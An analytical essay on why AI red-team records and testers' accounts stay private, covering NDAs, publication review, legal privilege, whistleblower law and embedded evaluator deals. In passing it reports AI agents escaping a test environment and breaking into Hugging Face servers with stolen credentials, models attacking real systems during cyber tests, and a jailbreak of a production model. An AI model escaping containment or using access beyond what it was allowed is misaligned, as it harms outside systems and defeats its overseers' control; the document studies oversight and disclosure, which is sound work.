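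This release was easier to make than it would be today. Anthropic had no public chatbot at the time, so a stranger who read the attacks could not use them against a product with millions of users. The workers who wrote the attacks were also mostly amateurs. A company would have reason to hesitate over a comparable release in 2026, because it might contain working attacks by specialists on a model that people use every day.

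Some later datasets are larger. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft mentions a public collection of more than 200,000 attack prompts, about five times the number of conversations in Anthropic's release. But Microsoft presents it as part of joint research on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, not as a record of its own red team's operations. Gray Swan's benchmark likewise came from public competitions.

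Researchers who want to build better defences may prefer these newer collections, which contain more recent attacks, but the collections show less about how company red-teamers work. Competition entrants try to win a prize under published rules, while a company's testers have to decide which harms matter, when to give up on an attack, and whether a doubtful reply is bad enough to report. Anthropic's crowd workers were not professional red-teamers either, but they worked under the company's instructions.

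### How much detail the documents give

In early 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, comparing the exercises' scope, structure and criteria for success. They found that basic questions were still open, including what "red-teaming" meant and what part it could play in regulation. They accepted that companies might red-team effectively in private, but argued that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that may not protect anyone.

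They also drew up a question bank for people who plan or report red-teaming exercises. The table below applies similar questions to three company accounts, one from before their study and two from after it. A dash means that the point is left open, not that the document omits it.

| | Anthropic's 2022 paper and dataset | Microsoft's image case study (2025) | Outside tests in the Claude Fable 5.1 card (2026) |
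|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Full conversations | The technique and one example | Kinds of query |
| Number of testers | 324 | Not given | Two firms, one with an automated attacker |
| Hours | – | Not given | About 74 at one firm |
| Testers' expertise | Crowd workers | Not given | Specialist firms |
| Success criteria | Tester's own rating, 0 to 4 | Illegal content, with no scoring rule | Attacker gets useful information |
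| Failed attempts | Included in the data | Mentioned but not counted | 198 of 200 queries at one firm |
| Fixes | Compares several safety methods | Not given | – |

Microsoft's case study is the easiest of the three to understand but the hardest to check. The testers tried "a variety of techniques" before they found the one that worked, and a reader cannot tell how many. The case study doesn't include a fix because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues write, their team only identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for dealing with them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the attack still works.

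Anthropic's card gives better numbers. It includes the failed attempts, so readers can work out how much the test proves. Gray Swan's attacker had no success on 100 plainly harmful queries. If those queries were typical and independent, the attacker's true success rate is probably below about 3 percent, since a higher rate would produce at least one success in at least 95 percent of such tests. Readers could not have calculated this from a statement that the attacker "found no serious problems."

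Trajectory Labs sent a request every 41 seconds on average over its 74 hours. No one person could keep writing thoughtful attacks at that speed for long, so the firm must have used software, had several people working at once, or sent many small variations on the same prompts. Careful work by biologists would be a very different test from a script rewording a few hundred questions, even if both took 74 hours and produced the same number of requests.

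### The case that disclosure is extensive

Companies can reasonably argue that they now publish a great deal. The Free Systems collection includes seven Anthropic models from April to September 2026. It lists OpenAI's document for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Microsoft has published 20 cards for its applications and platforms since January 2026, and reports that over the past year it hired ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. Few academic papers describe their testing at such length.

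Anthropic also published detailed assessments in September and October 2026 of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. A company mainly interested in its image might not have disclosed these incidents. But companies write such assessments after something has gone wrong, so they cannot replace records from ordinary testing, where red teams learn most of what they know.

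Red-teaming has grown too. Microsoft reports that its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws its five case studies from about 80 operations over nearly four years. If companies kept publishing case studies at the same pace while their red teams did more work, the public would see a shrinking share of that work even as the number of published pages rose.

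The table supports the companies' case on some points. The Fable 5.1 card gives hours, counts of requests and a failure rate for outside tests, which is more than Microsoft's case study offers. But only the 2022 release contains the complete exchanges. Even if Anthropic added another hundred pages of results to a card, outsiders could not check how the judges scored the replies without seeing the replies.

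Large companies publish many conclusions, useful accounts of their methods and some of the best free tools, and they write a substantial share of the safety papers, so the claim that industry publishes little is too broad. They appear much less ready to release full records of attacks on their current products. This also matters for interview studies, because researchers who cannot read the records have a greater need to interview the people who made them.

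### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026, a scheme meant to bring outsiders directly into red teaming. Siva Kumar, of the company's AI Red Team, acknowledges at the start that "most AI safety testing still happens inside the walls of individual organizations," and argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that the testing now requires.

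As part of the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories do not owe Microsoft any particular result. Two have said they received $25,000 each: a group at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*) and NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). If all 18 received that amount, the total would be $450,000.

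A $25,000 gift would pay for many model queries or some months of a student's time, but not for a research programme. It protects independence better than a contract to test a particular product would. However, the announcement does not mention releasing Microsoft's own red-team records, so the laboratories may study the same public datasets as before with slightly more money.

The other part of the scheme could do more to narrow the gap between academic and industry red-teaming. Microsoft is assembling a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts to help with its red-teaming where it lacks the necessary knowledge. An academic who joined would see how a company chooses its targets and decides which findings are serious, which is hard to learn from a paper. How much they could later describe in public would depend on the terms they had agreed to.

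## Company rules and contracts that limit what red-teamers can say

Suppose a university researcher emails a red-teamer at a large AI company to ask for an hour's anonymous interview about how the team works. The red-teamer would like to help, but she signed a confidentiality agreement, so she asks her manager. The manager forwards the request to the legal department, where a lawyer wonders what she might reveal about an unreleased model. Someone in communications then considers how her words would look in a headline. Any of these four people can stop the interview, often just by not replying.

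This sequence is partly inference, because little is on record about how companies handle interview requests. Companies have published some of their contracts with outside testers, and journalists have described how two companies review research papers. The closest evidence comes from Bieringer and colleagues, whom two multinationals turned down after internal risk assessments. The researchers thought many companies were wary because the subject touched on compliance and intellectual property.

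Requiring a chain of approvals can reduce participation even if no approver is hostile to research. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 32 percent of the people they invited from outside industry and 19 percent of those they invited from within it. If the two groups were equally willing, three extra approvers who each said yes 84 percent of the time would explain the difference, since 0.32 × 0.84³ ≈ 0.19. The difference may also be due to chance, and some employees surely agree without asking anyone.

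The people who decide whether a red-teamer can take part in a study have little reason to agree. If the study is anonymous, the company gets no public credit for its openness, and an embarrassing quotation could cause trouble for whoever gave permission.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, write that employees who red-team may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching an NDA or corporate norms. A company can take legal action over a breached NDA, while employees who break a norm risk displeasing their manager, even on subjects that no contract mentions. The essay does not draw on internal information from Microsoft, and its authors say "may", so it is better evidence that the problem is plausible than that it is common.

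OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside groups that assess models before release. Under one excerpt, testers may use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and is approved by OpenAI in writing before "any publication or disclosure". "Disclosure" probably covers interviews as well as papers, although the excerpt doesn't mention interviews.

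Confidential information includes the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. Before OpenAI published excerpts of the agreement, a tester who followed it strictly could not have told an interviewer which questions it prevented them from answering.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on publicly available versions of a model without OpenAI's approval. But this permission to publish is for information in a researcher's own publication. It is unclear whether it would cover the same person's remarks in someone else's interview study, so a cautious tester would ask first.

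Individual experts have worked under similar restrictions. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that projects were often subject to NDAs or could stay confidential "for an indefinite period". Members might contribute only five hours a year and could still publish their other research. OpenAI also noted that it had published many red-teaming findings. The terms may have changed.

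Some agreements also give a company some control over finished reports. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to review and approve reports by evaluation firms that are new to its models, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

There is less evidence about contractors who red-team through data vendors. Scheuerman found that most contract workers could not say which technology companies they worked for. A contractor probably owes confidentiality to the vendor and, through the vendor, to the AI company, and may not know which of them could approve an interview. If a contractor talked, the vendor could stop offering them tasks without either company having to dismiss them. These last points are inferences, and seeing a few real vendor contracts would help greatly to confirm or refute them.

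### Trade secrets and unreleased models

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable partly because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The second requirement gives company lawyers a reason to refuse even harmless interviews, because a company that lets its staff talk freely about their work may later find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable steps.

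Much of what a red-teamer knows would be useful to a competitor. A list of attacks that failed could save another company weeks of testing, and a description of how a filter works could help it build a similar one. Even an interviewer's bland question about how the team decides what to attack can lead to a secret, because a truthful answer might include the release date of an upcoming product.

OpenAI's published terms treat all outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, including anything the tester discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if the company has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. A result from a pre-release test can therefore stop being confidential under this rule once the model is released. It may still need approval, because the agreement separately lists the tester's work as confidential.

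The definition applies to particular versions and snapshots of a model, some of which are never released. A company would be unlikely to release the helpful-only version of its leading model, so under these terms some of the most informative results could stay confidential permanently.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports the same difficulty between companies and outside evaluators. A person familiar with their dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. If a filter caught most attacks only because it searched for certain phrases, for instance, that fact would be both a design secret and a serious weakness.

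### Publication review

Publication review is a company's internal approval process for papers, talks and interviews. The best-known recent example is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The changes made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques.

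According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another summary of the newspaper's report, DeepMind blocked some papers, including ones that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors and, in some cases, ones that might have looked "hostile" because they revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that some of the withheld work was about OpenAI's models.

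Reviews of this kind would affect red-teaming more than most research, because red-teaming papers usually report failures. Such a paper may embarrass the company if it covers the company's own model, or start a dispute if it covers a competitor's. The safest subjects are general methods and models that nobody has a commercial interest in defending. A six-month embargo may also delay the results until after the company has substantially changed or replaced the model.

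All three articles retell one investigation, so their agreement does not independently confirm its findings. The investigation relied on current and former researchers. DeepMind acknowledged changing its policy but said it remained committed to publishing research.

Nolan also cites an analysis by the data firm Zeki, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggested that the publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff. The rules are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish far fewer papers than DeepMind, yet in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each departure and Anthropic hired 22. Staff also told Nolan about rivals' pay offers and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone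 public.

The best first-hand account is *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, in which Brundage explains leaving the company in 2024 after more than six years. Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led the work on its first system cards. Brundage had also helped write several versions of its publication policy, and still thought some limits were reasonable in industry. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that Brundage found it hard to publish on all the subjects that seemed important.

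Brundage's account is credible partly because it is mild. He also gave other reasons for leaving OpenAI and recommended it as a place to work. But his complaint was mainly about policy research, and a red-teamer's experience of review could be better or worse.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's original report relied on four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. If the sources were right, a company's reviewers may object to a paper's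 conclusion even when the paper contains no trade secrets or dangerous methods.

Interviews are harder for a company to review than papers because a lawyer can delete a sentence from a draft but not something a red-teamer has already told a professor. The company may therefore find it simpler to refuse an interview than to supervise it. Researchers can help by sending their questions in advance and letting participants check quotations, as Harvey and colleagues did. But if the company also checks the quotations, participants are no longer anonymous to the people most likely to punish them.

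### Working attacks and dangerous findings

Companies also have safety reasons for secrecy. A published jailbreak can help criminals until the developer fixes it, and it may work on other companies' models. Sherwood News reports that when the American government objected to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the same technique could affect models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that published such an attack after fixing its own model might still endanger users of another.

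Some findings are unsafe to publish even after the model is fixed. Ahmad and colleagues mention that scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. If a tester got such a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the transcript would still contain that explanation after the model was fixed.

This is a strong reason to withhold raw records, but a weaker one to refuse an interview. An academic who studies red-teaming usually wants to know how a team sets priorities, divides its work and settles disagreements about severity, none of which requires disclosing a working attack. An interview still carries some risk, because attackers who learned that the filters are poor in a particular language would know where to start, even without an example. The interviewer and the red-teamer could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand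 not to discuss weaknesses the company hasn't fixed.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) advises that these documents may include the prompts, outputs and activity logs of generative AI systems. That probably covers many red-team records, although the firm was writing about AI data in general.

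Suppose a red team reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company releases it without fixing the problem, and a family later sues. The report would help the family's lawyers show that the company knew. ITLawCo, a legal consultancy, calls this danger "knowledge liability" and gives the example of an imaginary company whose red team gets a model to produce something resembling copyrighted material. The consultancy recommends involving lawyers from the start so that legal privilege protects the findings.

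Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit when their purpose is to get or give legal advice. Most American courts look at a communication's primary purpose, according to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. The case for privilege is clearest when a company red-teams to check that it complies with a particular law, or to find outputs that could make it legally liable. Testing mainly to improve a product has a business purpose, so copying a lawyer into the e-mails would probably not make them privileged.

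Legal privilege makes an approved interview riskier for the company than an unapproved one. A company can lose privilege by voluntarily sharing a protected communication with an outsider. An employee who talks without permission usually cannot waive the privilege, because it belongs to the company, but if the legal department approves the interview, a court might decide that the company has waived it. A lawyer who thinks the study is worthwhile therefore still has a reason not to approve it in writing.

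Privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, but they can still be questioned in court about the underlying facts, including whether the model produced a particular reply. Companies also do not seem to put litigation above every other concern, since they publish system cards with hundreds of pages about their models' flaws. A record of testing carefully and fixing problems promptly could help a company defend itself. Some of the lawyers who recommend running red teams this way sell that service, and their guidance is not evidence of how many AI companies follow it.

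### What a red-teamer gains by agreeing

Even a red-teamer with permission may not find an interview worth the trouble. Bieringer and colleagues offered each participant a €20 voucher for an interview that lasted 40 minutes on average, and Harvey and colleagues offered a $75 gift card. Participants also get the satisfaction of helping and perhaps some influence over how academics understand their work, but they don't get their names on the paper.

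The possible cost is much larger, though unlikely. Suppose dismissal would cost a red-teamer $150,000 in lost pay and shares. A $75 gift card compensates for that risk only if the chance of dismissal is below 1 in 2,000. Few people would do this calculation, but many would sense that the money isn't the reason to take part.

Publishing a paper or dataset can help the careers of people who think of themselves as researchers. ITdaily reports that one of them told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". PhD students made up most of the participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, and attention to a dataset can help them get their next job. A red-teamer in a security or product group may have less reason to publish, because promotion there probably depends on finding problems and getting them fixed. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies also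 have little incentive, internal or external, to disclose much about how they red-team. These incentives could explain some of the difference in participation even where no contract restricts publication, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms

An NDA forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it relies only on public information. OpenAI once required departing staff to accept both. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who left the company risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

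In May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not take away their vested shares, and it released them from the clause unless the company had made the same promise in return. Later that year, it published a policy for employees who want to raise concerns, which included a way to report them anonymously. Confidentiality duties remained in force.

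A person who leaves OpenAI on the standard terms can therefore tell an academic that the red team was badly run, but may not be able to describe the tests that led them to think so. This is a real improvement for public criticism but helps research less, because research depends on those details.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Many red-teamers would qualify, but someone who tests only for bigoted remarks might not. The protection does not cover contractors.

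The Act prohibits a company from punishing these employees for making certain reports, or using a contract to prevent those reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or a colleague who handles such risks and has the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

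The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and others as well as employees, but directs them first to internal or official channels. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. American trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

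An ordinary research interview meets none of these conditions, because the academic is not an official and a red-teamer who describes how the team divides its work is not reporting a crime or a catastrophe. A red-teamer could therefore have no legal protection when telling a professor how often the team meets, even though the same person could be protected when telling the attorney general that a model can help build a weapon.

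Whistleblower laws don't cover research interviews because researchers want information in order to publish it. The laws override a contract so that someone with the power to act can learn of a danger, and they limit the damage by sending the information to people who can keep it confidential. If they also covered interviews, almost any confidentiality agreement would become unenforceable once a researcher asked to talk.

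American labour law may protect some of what a red-teamer says in an interview. It gives most employees who are not supervisors a right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include speaking to outsiders. A red-teamer who joined colleagues in complaining about the strain of reading violent material might have some protection, but not for discussing attack methods. Few people would want to risk their job to test what the law covers.

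### When secrecy protects the public

The best recent case for secrecy concerns encryption. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

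A company can repair its own chatbot in days, but many organisations would have to replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would give attackers a head start on everyone who has not moved. The joint statement also cites a counterargument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies published a conclusion that lets others prepare and withheld the details that would help an attacker, which seems a reasonable compromise.

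By contrast, publishing the papers that reportedly made Gemini look worse than its competitors would mainly have harmed Google. A comparison of two models' performance would not help anyone build a weapon. It could help a hospital or a school choose between them, so the public loses useful information when a company withholds it.

Even commercial secrecy has some public benefits. Companies may look harder for failures, and testers may write more candidly, if they know that competitors and journalists won't read every result. This is a reason to let companies test in private, and perhaps to let them delay publication, but not to let them keep an unfavourable comparison secret forever.

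In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the two kinds of harm overlapped. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that they believed could give users information for a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials and the Treasury secretary. The government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) article. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

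Publishing the exact technique could have helped attackers, so there was a public-safety reason to keep it secret. But the news that a jailbreak existed was enough to take two products off the market, even though Amazon had shared the finding privately. A manager who remembers this might sincerely cite public safety when refusing to let a red-teamer be interviewed, while also wanting to protect the company's revenue. The academic who asked for the interview could not tell which reason mattered more, and the manager might not know either.

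### The causes ranked by documentary evidence

1. **NDAs and rights of approval.** OpenAI has published the wording for outside testers. For employees, Gillespie and colleagues say only that NDAs may stop them from raising concerns publicly, and much of the account of vendors' contractors is inference.
2. **Trade secrets and unreleased models.** The same contracts name unreleased models and their outputs, and Reuters describes the resulting arguments over redactions.
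3. **Publication review.** Brundage gives a named, first-hand account of OpenAI. The evidence on DeepMind comes from one newspaper investigation and the company's acknowledgement that its policy changed.
4. **Dangerous findings.** The joint statement on cryptography documents the reason for withholding methods, but it says nothing about interviews.
5. **Fear of lawsuits.** Lawyers' published advice explains the risk without showing how often AI companies act on it.
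6. **Weak career rewards.** Gillespie and colleagues make the general point about incentives, and the rest is mostly inference.

This order could be quite different from the order of importance. Contracts leave a written record, but a busy red-teamer who sees no benefit in an interview can delete the e-mail request without leaving one.

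## Disputes over sharing safety findings with outsiders

Contracts and company policies set out what could happen to someone who shares too much. Several disputes in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what happens in practice. They are only indirect evidence about interview refusals, because they involved safety researchers and professional evaluators, few of whom would call themselves red-teamers, and none began with a request for an academic interview. But a company had invited most of the outsiders in these cases, on agreed terms. If sharing information was hard even then, a red-teamer might reasonably expect more trouble from talking to a professor the company doesn't know.

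### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

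On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After the three published a letter on October 8 about their dismissal, the company replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

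Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason, in a meeting and never in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. After OpenAI gave the reason, a security guard took Korbak's badge.

Wang said OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to METR, that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. She told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

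Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their letter, Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site that published an article on the subject in September.

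OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, since describing an employee's misconduct in detail risks a lawsuit and might require repeating the sensitive information. Korbak's account is also hard to check, because the reason was given only in conversation and there is no document to compare with the company's statement. The accounts could even be partly compatible, since an employee and an employer can sincerely disagree about whether a conversation was part of the job or broke a rule.

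### What colleagues could infer from the dismissals

The three researchers wrote in their letter that communications about their dismissal were making current employees "afraid to speak". They knew their former colleagues well, but they also had an interest in making the company look bad, and nobody has surveyed the staff. The letter is therefore modest evidence that some employees were afraid, but it doesn't show how many.

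Even so, such a fear could spread. If OpenAI is right that Korbak gave METR material the rules plainly forbade, employees who follow procedure have little to worry about. If OpenAI instead objected to ordinary conversations with an evaluator it had hired, even authorised contact is risky. Employees who don't know which is true have to guess where the limit lies, and the safest course is to avoid any conversation their job doesn't require, including academic interviews.

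OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo, so they may know more than the public. A clear explanation of what the three had done wrong could have reassured people who work with outsiders, but a memo as general as the public statements probably wouldn't have helped much.

The dismissals would in any case be weak evidence about red-teamers at other companies. A red-teamer at Microsoft or Google works under a different employer's rules and may never have met anyone from METR. But more people hear about a dismissal than about an interview that went well. Academics rarely announce that a participant spoke to them without consequences, because they have promised to keep participants anonymous.

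### Negotiations over what evaluators can publish

The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors less access. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating with evaluators over embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the two companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

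This seemed at odds with what the companies had said a month earlier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The talks were still moving quickly, so the final terms could differ from the companies' early demands.

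According to these sources, the companies mainly worried that evaluators would carry proprietary information to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

Each measure has an obvious purpose but also a drawback. An employee may be less frank with an evaluator about a badly run test if another employee is watching. A ban on evaluators working with both companies at once would protect trade secrets, but few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and an organisation such as METR, which works with both, would need separate teams.

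The public promises may also have been narrower than they sounded. A right to publish "key findings" doesn't necessarily include the evidence for them. Evaluators with editorial independence could write every sentence themselves and still have to wait before publishing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one of the seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September was that the company should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay like this is normal in computer security, where it protects users. Its effect on research depends on how long it lasts and who decides that the problem is fixed.

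### OpenAI's terms of November 16

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One was METR, so OpenAI had not ended its relationship with METR. The others were Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

The assignments differ a good deal in size and purpose. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to study models during training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce agreed to review OpenAI's internal tests for six weeks, starting in early December (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR's first assignment covers a single large training run, and METR can set its own priorities within it.

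Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). That doesn't make it less useful to OpenAI, but readers who want an independent judgement of the company should probably give it less weight than the other three.

OpenAI decides how much access each assessor gets. Transluce can ask for more during its pilot, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks.

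#### Grounds for withholding material

OpenAI's earlier contracts required assessors to get its written approval for publications. The company said it reviewed them for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy review can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute conclusions it dislikes.

The new agreements are better for the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns through its access to OpenAI, so its effect would depend largely on how often OpenAI used it.

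Both organisations can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this kind of openness about its working conditions "meta-transparency". Suppose a report concludes that a safeguard works well but gives no evidence. If it adds that OpenAI removed the three experiments on which the conclusion mainly rests, readers at least know to treat the conclusion as the opinion of well-informed people, and can ask OpenAI why it removed the experiments.

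Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about any such model. Two months earlier, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release. The public could therefore learn little about the models for which embedded assessment was meant to be most useful.

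Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is outside OpenAI's management. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This could get a dangerous problem fixed, but it won't help academics learn how OpenAI tests its models.

#### Conversations with employees

The rules on conversations are the most relevant to the problem of interviews. Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

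Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report the finding, subject to redactions. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account. If it declines, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

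There is a decent argument for this rule. People misremember things and pass on rumours, so a statement the company stands behind is more reliable than a casual remark. The rule also means employees don't need to worry that a careless sentence will appear in a report. But many of the things interviewers want to know are not recorded in logs. If a red-teamer thinks managers ignore findings that arrive late in a product's schedule, the company is unlikely to confirm it, and an evaluator may have no other way to find out whether it is true.

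OpenAI also limits which employees Apollo can talk to. If someone not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would discourage employees with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

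Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Academics interview red-teamers for much the same reason.

#### Cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally bars someone who has seen a company's secrets from certain other work for a time, such as a job at a competitor. This addresses the fear of leaks that Reuters described. It can also protect independence, since an evaluator who hopes to join the company soon may not want to criticise it.

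The burden of this restriction falls on the individual evaluator. For a permanent employee of METR, a few months away from other companies may be a minor nuisance. A doctoral student who joined an embedded team just before looking for a job could find it much harder to accept, especially if it ruled out several of the most likely employers. Long restrictions would therefore tend to favour evaluators from established organisations over academics.

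### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on October 15, two days after the Reuters report, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not share all safety-relevant information with the public because some was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It presented deep access for evaluators as the alternative.

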